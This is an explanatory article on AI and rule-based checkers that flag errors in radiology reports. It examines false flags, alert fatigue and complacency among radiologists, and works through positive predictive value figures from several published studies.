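# False alarms, alert fatigue and complacency when AI proofreads radiology reports

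## How reports are checked before signing, and the terms for what can go wrong

A radiology report describes what an X-ray, CT, MRI or ultrasound examination shows. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, writes the report, and the doctor who ordered the examination largely bases the patient's treatment on it. Many hospitals now run these reports through a *checker*, software that warns of possible errors in the text, such as a finding on the wrong side of the body. Older checkers apply fixed rules, while newer ones use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

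A warning about a report is called a *flag*, and some flags are false alarms. Radiologists who see many false alarms may start to dismiss flags out of habit, including correct ones, while those who see few may come to trust the software and reread their own text less carefully. Few researchers have measured either effect for report checkers, so most of the evidence comes from related tools, such as AI that reads images and drug-safety alerts in prescribing software.

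### From dictation to the official record

Every report starts with an order, the request that names the examination and, where relevant, the side of the body. In PowerScribe One, a reporting program from Microsoft, the radiologist opens the order, looks at the images and dictates, and speech recognition turns the dictation into text in real time. The program also stores ready-made passages, according to Microsoft's *Dictate, edit, and sign a report*, so a radiologist can insert a complete normal report and change only the parts that do not fit the patient. This saves time, but if the radiologist forgets to delete a normal sentence, it can contradict an abnormal finding later in the report.

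The radiologist then rereads and corrects the text, which is called *self-editing*. In its *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (revised 2025), the American College of Radiology describes the final report as the definitive record of the examination and states that radiologists should proofread it. In the United Kingdom, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) describe careful proofreading as "vital" because it can catch a missing negative, a substituted word or a finding reported on the wrong side.

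Medical transcriptionists used to type up radiologists' dictation, and the good ones noticed errors and sent the report back. Adam Flanders, a neuroradiologist in Philadelphia, recalled in the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) article *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports* that radiologists often relied on the transcriptionists. Without them, he said, the final check of the wording "fell fully to the radiologist". An AI checker partly restores that second reading. The errors it has to find can be one word long. RSNA's examples are a dropped "no" at the start of a sentence, "hyper" in place of "hypo", and millimetres that turn into centimetres. An ordinary spelling checker misses all of these because every word is a real one.

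In teaching hospitals, a second doctor also reads the report. A resident, who is still training in radiology, writes the draft for an attending, the American term for a fully qualified senior doctor. Microsoft's *Dictate, edit, and send a report for review* lists the resident's steps before sending the draft: correct the speech-recognition errors, deal with any flags, confirm that the report matches the order and reread the text. The draft then waits in a queue, where the attending can edit it, return it or sign it. Only an attending can make it final, according to Microsoft's *Route workflow*.

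*Sign-off* is the moment a radiologist approves the report, after which it becomes the official record. PowerScribe One can hold a signed report for a grace period, two minutes by default, during which the radiologist can still reopen and correct it. After that, according to Microsoft's *Sign a report*, any change requires an addendum, a further dictation attached to the signed text. The Royal College of Radiologists encourages hospitals to add a similar delay, solely for fixing typographical errors. The American College of Radiology allows a preliminary report to go out before sign-off so that doctors can start treatment. A checker that runs only at sign-off would be too late to catch errors before those doctors read the report.

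### Where a checker can act

A checker that works during dictation can catch a slip while the image is fresh in the radiologist's mind, but it also competes with the image for attention. David Yousem, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins, told RSNA that he would rather finish the report without looking at the dictated text, so he can keep his eyes on the images. He was objecting to templates and on-screen prompts, but his objection applies equally to a checker's flags.

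At sign-off the text is complete, so the checker can compare all of its parts, but other software also prompts the radiologist at that moment. Microsoft lists four such prompts: a request to confirm the signature, a spelling check, a warning about empty fields, and a notice of the patient's other examinations that still lack a report. If a hospital has switched all of these on, a warning about the wrong side may be one of several boxes the radiologist has to deal with before the next case.

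A checker can also run just after submission. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at a hospital in Wuhan, China, that checks a report once the doctor submits it and shows a pop-up within seconds if it finds an error. The radiologist has therefore finished writing and self-editing before any flag appears. Complacency is still possible, because a radiologist who knows the check is coming can reread less carefully. Some tools work later still. Microsoft's *Review the Mismatch Dashboard in mPower* describes a separate screen that lists reports with apparent mismatches of side, sex or age for someone to review.

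### Quality Check in PowerScribe One

Quality Check is the checker built into PowerScribe One. It compares the dictated text with the details of the order and of the patient, and Microsoft's *Quality Check* names three things it looks for:

- A mismatch of side, as when the order specifies the left wrist and the report mentions the right.
- A mismatch of sex, when the report contains anatomy or terms that do not fit the patient's recorded sex. The software suppresses this alert if the record gives a non-binary sex.
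- A possible critical finding, which the software recognises from a list of terms that the hospital's administrator controls.

Unlike the mismatch alerts, the alert for critical findings flags a result that may need urgent action, so it should go off for a collapsed lung even if the report has no errors. Even then, it takes up the radiologist's attention.

The alerts appear while the radiologist dictates. A yellow caution sign marks the line, an underline marks the words, a brief notification appears at the bottom of the report, and the side panels list the problem. When the radiologist corrects the text, the alert disappears. If a discrepancy remains at signing, a pop-up lets the radiologist review it or select OK to ignore it and continue, according to Microsoft's *Navigate in-line alerts*. Unlike the underlining, the pop-up is an *interruptive alert*, which the user must answer before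 continuing work. Radiologists can turn the pop-up on or off in their preferences and choose which types of check to run, but at least one type must stay on.

RadPair, a competing reporting product, gives individual users less choice because they cannot switch off its left/right checker themselves. The checker's warning has one button to review the dictation and another to proceed anyway. According to RadPair's *Transcript Checkers*, an active warning never blocks the signature.

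How often such a tool is wrong depends partly on how it processes language. A keyword rule looks for listed words, so it raises a flag if the order specifies the left side and the text contains "right". A language model also uses the surrounding words, so it can tell an error from a correct mention, and it can look for problems that nobody wrote a rule for. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a doctor orders a chest X-ray and an X-ray of the left shoulder, and the report mentions a fracture of the right collarbone. A crude rule would flag the sentence, but it can be correct because a chest X-ray shows both collarbones.

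The list of errors to look for can also be much longer. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, instructed their models to find typing and speech-recognition errors, wrong numbers and units, missing or added words, errors of interpretation, and contradictions between the findings and the impression (the summary at the end of a report). A wider search can catch more real errors but can also raise more false alarms. Even then, software that reads only the text cannot detect a fracture that the radiologist never mentioned, and the classification of errors in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* leaves out such omissions.

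### The four outcomes of a check

Suppose a doctor orders an X-ray of a patient's left knee. The radiologist sees a little fluid in the joint and describes it correctly in the findings, but then misspeaks, and the impression reads "Small effusion, right knee." It is a correct flag if the checker flags the mismatch and a missed error if it does not.

Now suppose the radiologist had made no mistake, and the impression read, "Small effusion, left knee. The right knee, imaged in March, had none." A checker that reacts to the word "right" produces a *false flag*, which is a flag on a report that has no error of the kind flagged. RadPair lists comparison with an earlier examination of the other side as one cause of false warnings in its own product. If the checker doesn't flag the report, the result is a *correct silence*.

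| | Checker raises a flag | Checker raises no flag |
|---|---|---|
| The impression names the wrong knee | Correct flag | Missed error |
| The impression is right and mentions the other knee in passing | False flag | Correct silence |

Run the checker on a large batch of reports, count how many fall into each cell, and four fractions follow:

- **Prevalence** = (correct flags + missed errors) ÷ all reports. This is the share of reports that contain an error before the checker runs.
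- **Sensitivity** = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + missed errors). This is the share of erroneous reports that the checker flags.
- **Specificity** = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false flags). This is the share of error-free reports that the checker leaves alone.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false flags). This is the share of flags that are correct.

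Developers tend to judge a checker by its sensitivity and specificity, which describe the software. Radiologists see only the flags, so their experience is closer to the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct. PPV can be low even when specificity is high, because most reports contain no error and false flags can outnumber correct ones.

These fractions depend on what each study counts. Weng and colleagues count reports, and a report is positive if it contains at least one left/right error. Salam and colleagues count individual errors, several of which can be in one report, so the two sensitivities do not measure quite the same thing. If the order is wrong and the report is right, a mismatch flag is false by the definition above, since the report contains no error, but it may still prompt a useful call to the doctor who placed the order.

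### What the radiologist does next

A radiologist who sees a flag can change the report or *override* the flag, which means dismissing it and leaving the text unchanged. Overriding is the right response to a false flag. Microsoft's *Leverage Quality Check* says that if the alert is expected, the user should proceed on clinical judgment. A high override rate may therefore mean that radiologists are careless or that many of the flags are false.

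*Alert fatigue* is a decline in users' response to warnings, including correct ones, after many false or unimportant warnings. A checker that flags every misplaced comma could have a perfect PPV and still cause alert fatigue, because its warnings would be correct but unimportant. In the knee example, a fatigued radiologist has closed so many needless pop-ups that week that they also close the one about the wrong knee.

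*Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking". The definition covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. For example, the radiologist responds to the false flag on the correct knee report by changing "right" to "left", so the sentence about the March examination now names the wrong knee. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when the checker does not flag the wrong knee and the radiologist misses it too.

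*Complacency* is checking less carefully because one believes a machine is also checking. It overlaps with automation bias, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. The distinction is still useful for report checking because complacency is a way of working, while an omission error happens only when there is something to miss. A complacent radiologist may therefore sign a hundred error-free reports without harm.

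Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, also distinguished compliance from reliance. *Compliance* is acting on a flag when one appears, and *reliance* is assuming that all is well, and signing, when none does. Alert fatigue is a loss of compliance, while complacency is too much reliance. The same radiologist can show both, clicking past the pop-ups but still taking their absence as a sign that the report is clean.

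Compliance is much easier to study than reliance. Each flag has a time and a place in the text, so a researcher can look up whether the radiologist changed the sentence afterwards. Reliance is harder to identify because an error-free report looks the same whether the radiologist reread every line or none. To detect it, a researcher has to find the errors that the checker missed and see whether radiologists let more of them through than they would have without a checker.

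## Three views of what an automated checker does to radiologists

Researchers who build report checkers mostly test the software by itself. Its effect on radiologists comes up in the discussion sections of their papers and in editorials, usually as a prediction, and the predictions conflict. Some expect a second reader whose mistakes take only a few seconds each to dismiss. Others expect so many false flags that radiologists learn to ignore all of them. A third view is the worry that radiologists will trust the checker and reread their own reports less carefully. Several researchers have argued for more than one of these views.

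### A cheap second reader

The case for checkers starts from workload. A senior radiologist who rereads every report will catch errors, but few busy departments can spare one. In 2024 Roman Gertz, a radiology resident in Cologne, and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could do this checking instead. They took 200 reports, inserted 150 errors into 100 of them, and asked GPT-4 and six radiologists to find them. GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), while the senior radiologists averaged 89.3% and the attendings and residents 80.0%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report and the fastest radiologist about 25. Gertz and colleagues put the cost per report at $0.03 for GPT-4 and $0.42 for the cheapest radiologist.

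*Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* (Hall, 2024) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, found 78% of left/right errors, while senior radiologists found 91%. But a second reader can be less accurate than the first and still help, as long as it catches some of the errors the first one missed.

Howard Forman, a professor of radiology at Yale, called language models an "Inexpensive and Effective Extra Set of Eyes" in the title of the editorial that accompanied the study. He reasoned that because payments are falling while the number of scans rises, radiologists should use technology that frees them for the work that needs their training. Yifan Peng of Weill Cornell Medicine, who trained a checker for chest X-ray reports, imagines "a smart proofreader sitting beside the radiologist" in RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*.

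Some newer studies include deployment plans. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, which tested the Chinese model Qwen3 on 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, recommends automatic alerts for clear factual errors, such as a wrong side, and suggests prompts for the radiologist to consider when the possible error is one of interpretation. The model took less than seven seconds per report, at an estimated cost of well under one US cent, and about one in ten of its flags was false.

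Other checkers are less precise. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 emergency reports, and over two-fifths of its flags were false. They argue that this matters little if a radiologist can dismiss a false flag "with brief verification". About a fifth of the false flags were still useful, for instance because they pointed to an impression that was too brief. They think the checker changes the radiologist's task from searching for errors to confirming them, which should help most when people are tired. That is plausible, but they timed the model and the radiologists separately and did not time a radiologist working through the model's flags.

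The best evidence for this view comes from the hospital in Wuhan where Pan and colleagues introduced their pop-up checker. The rate of errors in final reports fell from 4.19% to 0.85%, and 42 of the 46 radiologists surveyed felt that the system reduced stress. But the comparison is between two periods, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. The two periods cover more than 1.4 million reports, too many to reread by hand, so the error counts presumably come from the software, which would not count errors it cannot detect.

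### Rare errors and too many flags

The opposing view is that false flags will outnumber correct ones because few reports contain errors. Suppose 1% of reports contain an error and a checker leaves 90% of the error-free reports alone. In 1,000 reports, it raises at most 10 correct flags but 99 false ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use much the same example in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*. They expect the false flags to cause alert fatigue and leave radiologists with more work than before. They compare report checkers with software that predicts sepsis or warns of drug interactions, whose many false alarms hospitals tolerate because missing a real emergency is unacceptable.

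Kim and colleagues also object to tests like the one by Gertz and colleagues, in which half of the reports contain an error, because they leave few error-free reports for the checker to flag wrongly. Weng and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-4o's flags for left-right errors were correct on a test set with equal numbers of correct and altered reports, but only about one in five was correct on real reports.

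The time spent on false flags is a weaker objection. The best checker that Kim and colleagues built flagged 88 of 1,000 reports and found 14 errors. At 30 seconds per flag, reviewing them all would take 44 minutes, or about three minutes per error found. At two minutes per flag, the slowest pace they considered, it would take about 13 minutes per error. The fastest radiologist in the Cologne study would need about seven hours to proofread 1,000 reports. The argument therefore depends more on whether a radiologist who has got into the habit of dismissing flags, after 74 false ones, still looks properly at the 14 correct ones. Kim and colleagues cite research on other alerts to support this concern but did not test it themselves.

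Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of reports. Shen and colleagues found errors in 14.6% of their emergency reports, which no senior radiologist had yet reviewed, while the hospital in Kunming had errors in 4.6% of its reports. A checker used before senior review has more errors to find, so a larger share of its flags will be correct. That share also depends on the software. If the checker in the example flagged only 1% of error-free reports, it would raise about 10 false flags, roughly one for each correct flag.

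The people who make this argument don't oppose checkers. *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that most of GPT-4's flags on head CT reports were false but still called it a "feasible tool". The researchers thought it could "greatly lessen the workload" of trainees and attendings, according to AuntMinnie's *GPT-4 could prove useful proofreading CT reports*. The 2026 paper suggests using the checker first for urgent or high-risk patients, to get the most benefit while limiting alert fatigue.

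Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, has made a related complaint about AI that marks possible abnormalities on images. He told Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that it can slow radiologists down because they have to track down every detection and work out which ones are real. This applies only partly to text, because a radiologist can often dismiss a false flag by rereading one sentence, without going back to the scan. Langlotz also praised AI that drafts reports for saving time and effort.

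The view of Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, is closer to the worry about lost trust. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, she describes a radiologist who sees "a silly false positive", decides that the AI is not smart and dismisses it. She too was talking about AI that reads images.

### A good checker and a less careful radiologist

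The worry about complacency comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. *The digital scalpel*, an article about AI in surgery, summarises findings from aviation, nuclear power and process control that operators who trust a system enough become worse at noticing its errors. A more reliable machine can make this worse, because someone who has not seen it fail for a year has less reason to keep checking it than someone who has to correct it every day.

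Forman applied this worry to report checking in the same editorial where he welcomed an extra set of eyes. He asked whether a radiologist would still spend as much time proofreading after the software's review or would "do a more cursory review", and whether this could lead to worse reports. In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues also list automation bias among the risks of deployment.

Other doctors have made the same point about AI in general or about AI that reads images. Thomas Dratsch, who worked on the GPT-4 study with Gertz, also led an experiment on automation bias. He and his co-authors warned that radiologists who trust an AI system might "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them", according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. One doctor interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward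 Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* said, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore".

Some proposed workflows would make a missed error more likely to stay in the final report. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests having a model check each completed report in the background. The radiologist would reread the text only if the model flagged something; otherwise the report would become final. But in one of the paper's tests, the best model missed 9 of 19 errors where the report included something that should not be there, while the best radiologists missed only 2. The model also overlooked some normal sentences left over from templates. People who hold this view worry about the very change that Shen and colleagues welcome, from searching for errors to confirming flags.

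Would a radiologist who relies entirely on a checker do worse than a careful one who has none? That depends on how many errors are outside the checker's reach. If a radiologist measures a nodule at 5 mm but dictates 9 mm throughout, the text is consistent and only the image shows the error. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 40 errors. Careful rereading catches half of them, whatever their kind. The checker catches 80% of the errors that show in the text, including those that rereading missed, and none of the others. These numbers are invented, but they show what the outcome depends on:

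| Errors left in the signed reports | 30 errors show in the text, 10 do not | 20 errors show in the text, 20 do not |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rereading, no checker | 20 | 20 |
| Careful rereading and a checker | 8 | 12 |
| A checker, no rereading | 16 | 24 |

With the first mix of errors, the checker helps even if the radiologist stops rereading completely. With the second, signed reports contain more errors if rereading stops than they did before the checker was introduced, as Forman feared. In both cases, twice as many of the errors that do not show in the text get through when the radiologist stops rereading.

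Published tests provide little evidence about which mix is closer to reality. Zhou and colleagues and the Kunming study both left out errors that could be confirmed only by looking at the images again. Some errors may also be visible in the text but too hard for a given model to detect. One recent paper, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, reports such a failure for two older models that received no worked examples.

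### How radiologists could ignore and trust the same checker

Radiologists develop alert fatigue when they distrust a checker that raises too many false alarms, and they become complacent when they trust one that rarely flags anything. If a radiologist either trusted or distrusted a checker as a whole, a hospital would have to worry about only one of these problems at a time, because a radiologist who thinks the checker is useless has no reason to stop rereading reports.

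But a checker can raise many false alarms about one type of error and almost none about another. In the Kunming study, a quarter of the model's flags for contradictions between findings and impression were wrong, while its flags for slips such as wrong units or numbering were almost always right. Many of the most serious false flags in the study by Shen and colleagues were suggestions to add minor findings to the impression. A radiologist who gets several of these every day may start closing the pop-up without reading it, and so miss the one about an omitted fracture.

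The same radiologist may have noticed that the flags about left and right are nearly always correct, and stopped checking the sides. That is safe only if the checker also finds nearly all of the side errors, which the radiologist cannot tell from the flags. The Wuhan checker missed 8 of 35 side errors in its test. No text-only checker flags a wrong measurement that is consistent throughout the report, and a radiologist who takes the absence of flags to mean that there are no errors will sign the report with the error in it.

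Alert fatigue and complacency are hard to solve together. A hospital can reduce alert fatigue by switching off the flags that raise the most false alarms, but radiologists will then rarely see the checker make a mistake, which gives them more reason to assume a report is correct when the checker flags nothing.

### The questions that divide the three views

1. How many of the flags are false? The answer has to come from ordinary reports, with errors as rare as they normally are. If most flags are correct, the idea of a cheap second reader gains support and the argument from rare errors loses its starting point. The worry about complacency would remain, because it applies most to checkers that are usually right. If most flags are false, alert fatigue becomes more likely, but radiologists may still respond to the correct ones.

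2. Do radiologists ignore correct flags? It would favour the alert-fatigue view if they corrected fewer real errors after weeks of false flags than they did at the start. If they went on correcting nearly all of them, false flags would cost only time, as Shen and colleagues assume. A high override rate alone cannot decide this.

3. Do radiologists defer to the checker too much? The complacency view gains support if they change correct text because of a false flag, or if they miss more errors when the checker is silent than they would without one. Experiments on mammograms have found the second pattern when image-reading AI wrongly marked nothing, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Kottler suggests a simple test for image AI: if a tool is right 95% of the time and a radiologist accepts 99 of 100 results, someone should talk to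 that radiologist. If radiologists accept the correct flags and reject the false ones, the second-reader view is right about how people use the tool.

4. Does self-editing decline? One way to find out is to compare the drafts that radiologists submit before and after a hospital introduces a checker. More errors in the later drafts would suggest that radiologists are rereading less. This would count against the checker only if more errors also reached the signed reports, particularly errors that the software cannot detect. If the signed reports were as good as before or better, the time saved would be a benefit. Asking radiologists is not enough. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 4 of 65 said that they looked less thoroughly at scans on which the AI had found nothing, but people may be reluctant to admit this.

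5. Can better design help? When Kim and colleagues had the model re-examine its own suspicions in a separate step, the number of flagged reports fell by almost half, from 164 to 88 in 1,000, and it found no fewer errors. If radiologists then responded to more of the correct flags and still reread their reports, both alert fatigue and complacency would look like faults that developers can fix, and the case for a cheap second reader would be much stronger. If they reread less as the flags became more reliable, that would favour the complacency view. The alert-fatigue view would hold up best if, even with the improved checker, radiologists still dismissed correct flags along with the false ones.

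## How many of the flags are false

In tests on real reports, between 10% and 95% of flags have been false. The share varied with the software, how many errors the reports contained, and what each research team counted as an error.

### Why rare errors produce false flags

The positive predictive value depends on the checker's sensitivity and specificity and on the prevalence of errors:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

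PPV is the share of all reports that get a correct flag divided by the share that get any flag, correct or false. In the earlier example, with errors in 1% of reports and a specificity of 90%, a checker that finds every error has a PPV of 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99), or about 9%, which means about ten false flags for every correct one.

Specificity affects the PPV far more than sensitivity does. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% increases the PPV from 9% to about 50%. A checker with 99% specificity that misses a third of the errors, as GPT-4.1 did in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, would still have a PPV of 40%. As a rule of thumb, half the flags are correct when the percentage of error-free reports that the checker flags is about the same as the percentage of reports that contain an error. If 1% of reports contain an error, the checker can flag only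 about 1% of error-free reports before most of its flags are false.

The table shows the PPV of a checker that finds 90% of errors.

| Reports that contain an error | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 98% |
| 15% | 61% | 94% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The bottom row is typical of tests in which researchers plant errors in half of the reports. Even a mediocre checker looks good in such tests. For example, Weng and colleagues found that GPT-4o had a PPV of 98% on an artificial test in which half of the reports had a switched "left" or "right", but 22% on 1,804 real reports from another branch of the hospital, 18 of which had the wrong side.

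Most of that fall comes from the lower prevalence of errors. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 2% of the error-free reports in the artificial test, and at a prevalence of 1% the formula gives a PPV of 32%. The remaining drop, from 32% to 22%, came mostly from a higher false-flag rate, about 3%, on the error-free reports from the other branch. Reports from that branch covered an average of 2.5 orders each, compared with about 2 in the artificial test.

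Small tests also measure the false-alarm rate imprecisely. Zhou and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 100 error-free reports, and it wrongly flagged three of them. With so few reports, the actual rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. If 1.4% of a hospital's reports contained an error, the PPV could then be anywhere from 12% to 53%, so the hospital could not tell from such a test whether most of the flags would be false.

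### Checkers whose flags are mostly false

The largest test with a low PPV is the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who ran GPT-4 on 10,000 head CT reports that physicians had deemed free of errors. GPT-4 found 96 real errors that the physicians had missed, but its PPV was only 0.05, or about 19 false flags for each correct one. That figure comes from the study's abstract. The group's 2026 paper gives the earlier result as 6%, with about 15 false flags per correct one.

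At a PPV of 0.05, 96 correct flags imply about 1,900 flags in total. If each was on a different report, GPT-4 flagged nearly a fifth of the reports, and its specificity was only about 82%. So the PPV was low both because errors were rare and because GPT-4 flagged many reports without errors.

Kim and colleagues judged 14% of the false flags potentially beneficial. According to *GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool for Head CT Reports*, a trade press summary, these flags led to clearer wording, better grammar and the addition of relevant details. If they count as useful, the useful share of all flags rises from 5% to only about 18%.

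Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false flags by dividing the proofreading into steps. They took 1,000 reports from the same public database, 250 each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI, and left out any that hospital staff had marked as erroneous. For comparison, they first gave each complete report to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a single prompt to find errors and remove its own false alarms. About 6% of its flags were correct (PPV 0.063).

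The full method has three passes:

1. *Extraction.* A small, cheap model, GPT-4.1-nano, keeps the findings and the impression and removes headers, clinical history and notes on technique. It also merges any addenda into the text.
2. *Detection.* The more capable o3 reads the cleaned text and lists every possible error.
3. *Verification.* In a separate prompt, o3 re-examines each suspected error in the context of the whole report and drops those that are acceptable in routine practice.

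Extraction followed by a single o3 prompt raised the PPV only to 0.079. Splitting detection and verification into separate prompts raised it to 0.159. The researchers reason that a model doing both jobs at once has to trade one off against the other, while a separate detector can flag more doubtful cases because the verifier will remove the weak ones.

The number of reports a person would have to review fell from 192 to 88, although the counts in the paper's table add up to 191 for the single prompt. The number of real errors found rose from 12 to 14. The cost of running the models fell from $9.72 to $5.57 per 1,000 reports, mainly because the small model shortened the text that o3 had to read.

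The PPV estimate is based on only 14 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 25%. The PPV also depends on the model and on how clean the reports already are. With the smaller o4-mini in place of o3, it fell to 0.081. On a public set of 300 chest X-ray reports that was already clean, adding the extraction step lowered the PPV from 0.083 to 0.047, and adding the verification step then raised it to 0.105.

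### What the false flags are about

Two radiologists sorted a random sample of 30 false flags from each version of the system into six types. The table compares the single prompt with the three passes.

| What the checker did | Single prompt | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Treated a header, the history or a technique note as part of the findings | 3 | 0 |
| Compared statements about different parts of the body | 2 | 0 |
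| Flagged a small difference in spelling, abbreviation or format | 2 | 0 |
| Replaced acceptable wording with a term it preferred | 12 | 16 |
| Claimed a contradiction without enough support | 11 | 13 |
| Reacted to a flaw introduced by the extraction step | 0 | 1 |

In one of the paper's examples, a report described the heart and great vessels as normal in its chest section and a vein as compressed in its abdominal section, and the single-prompt version wrongly flagged this as a contradiction. In another, the report said the liver had a normal overall shape and contained numerous lesions. Both statements can be true, and the verification step classified them as compatible.

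In the table, preferred wording accounts for a larger share of a smaller total with the three passes. If the samples are representative, the number of such flags fell from about 70 in 1,000 reports with the single prompt to about 40 with the three passes. The remaining flags could still be among the most irritating, since the radiologist has already chosen a good word. Kim and colleagues point out that flags about meaning may also take longer to dismiss than flags about a date in the header. The time saved could therefore be smaller than the drop in flags suggests.

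Weng and colleagues found a different mix of causes in 59 wrong answers from GPT-4o, nearly all of them false flags. In 28 cases, the model flagged a legitimate style of reporting as an error, such as describing both sides together. In nine, its reasoning was inconsistent. For example, its output stated that the sides matched but flagged the report anyway. Another 11 reports did have a problem, such as no mention of one of the examinations ordered, but it was unrelated to left and right. Those 11 flags count as false because they named the wrong kind of error, though they might still have been useful to a radiologist who reread the report.

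### Checkers whose flags are mostly correct

The highest PPV on ordinary reports, 0.90, comes from the hospital in Kunming. For *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists each read all 95,582 reports and settled disagreements by consensus. They found errors in 4,431 reports (4.6%), and Qwen3 flagged 99% of these. Reading every report let the researchers measure how many errors the model missed. Kim and colleagues couldn't do this because they reviewed only the flagged reports.

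The result held up at a second hospital, where the model's average precision across the categories was 0.92 on 44,839 reports. At the first hospital, the model was weakest at comparing the findings with the impression. When it flagged something in one section as missing from the other, it was right 83% of the time.

Qwen3's 96% accuracy in an earlier test is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The researchers used that test, on 10,000 of the reports, to choose between five models, and Qwen3 came first, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others. Accuracy here is the share of all answers that were right, so when about 95% of reports are error-free, a checker that never flags anything is about 95% accurate. At 96%, four answers per 100 reports are wrong, and if all four were false flags, there would be almost as many false flags as correct ones. Accuracy on the full set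 was 99%, so the researchers may have counted differently in the two tests.

Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, kept the number of flags low by requiring two models to agree. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on examples of reporting errors, then ran it and GPT-4 on 55,339 chest X-ray reports from patients with heart failure. They flagged a report only if both models found the same type of error in it, which left 606 reports, about 1% of the total.

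Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the 606 flagged reports. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163. The PPV is therefore 50% if both must agree, or 82% if one radiologist's opinion is enough. The sample contained 50 reports for each of four error types, regardless of how common each type was among the 606, so the PPV for all the flags could be higher or lower.

Requiring two models to agree also means missing more errors, because an error is flagged only if both detect it. In an earlier test with planted errors, GPT-4 detected 39% of transcription errors, such as misheard medical terms. On similar reports, the pair could detect at most 39% of these errors, however good the other model was. Sun and colleagues did not check the unflagged reports for missed errors.

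### Why the results are so far apart

Errors were more than three times as common in the Kunming reports as in those of Kim and colleagues, where the checkers found errors in 1.4%. Qwen3's results imply about 490 false flags on 91,151 error-free reports, a specificity of about 99.5%. At an error rate of 1.4%, the same checker would raise about 14 correct flags and 5 false ones per 1,000 reports. Its PPV would be about 0.72, which is lower than 0.90 but far above 0.159.

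The three-pass checker wrongly flagged about 7.5% of error-free reports. Even if it found every error, its PPV at Kunming's prevalence would be about 0.39. Qwen3 raised nine correct flags for every false one, while the three-pass checker raised about one correct flag for every five false ones, so Qwen3's ratio of correct to false flags was nearly fifty times higher. Prevalence accounts for a factor of about 3.4, and Qwen3's lower rate of false flags on error-free reports accounts for a factor of about 14.

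Prevalence explains much more of Shen and colleagues' result on emergency reports. Their PPV was 56.5%, far higher than any Kim and colleagues achieved, but DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged about 13% of the reports in which it had found no real error. If only 1.4% of reports had contained errors, its PPV would have been about 10%. Shen and colleagues warn against applying a PPV to a setting with a different error rate.

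The Kunming researchers gave the model only the type of scan, the examination, the findings and the impression, which left out most of the material that confused o3 when it read whole reports. This can explain only a small part of the gap, because extraction alone improved the PPV only a little in the test by Kim and colleagues.

The choice of model affects how many flags are false. Switching from o3 to o4-mini roughly halved the PPV of the three-pass method. But a newer or larger model does not necessarily produce fewer false flags. With a single prompt, o3 wrongly flagged about 18% of error-free reports, much the same as GPT-4 had done on head CT reports. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), language models trained specifically for the field had substantially fewer false positives than open-source models about a thousand times as large.

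But that comparison used 11,500 reports with inserted errors, and small models can do well on such reports and then fail on real ones. Weng and colleagues trained ClinicalBERT, a small model for medical text, to find left-right errors. Its PPV was 98% on reports with inserted errors and 5% on real reports. Fewer than half of the words that most influenced its confident mistakes related to left or right.

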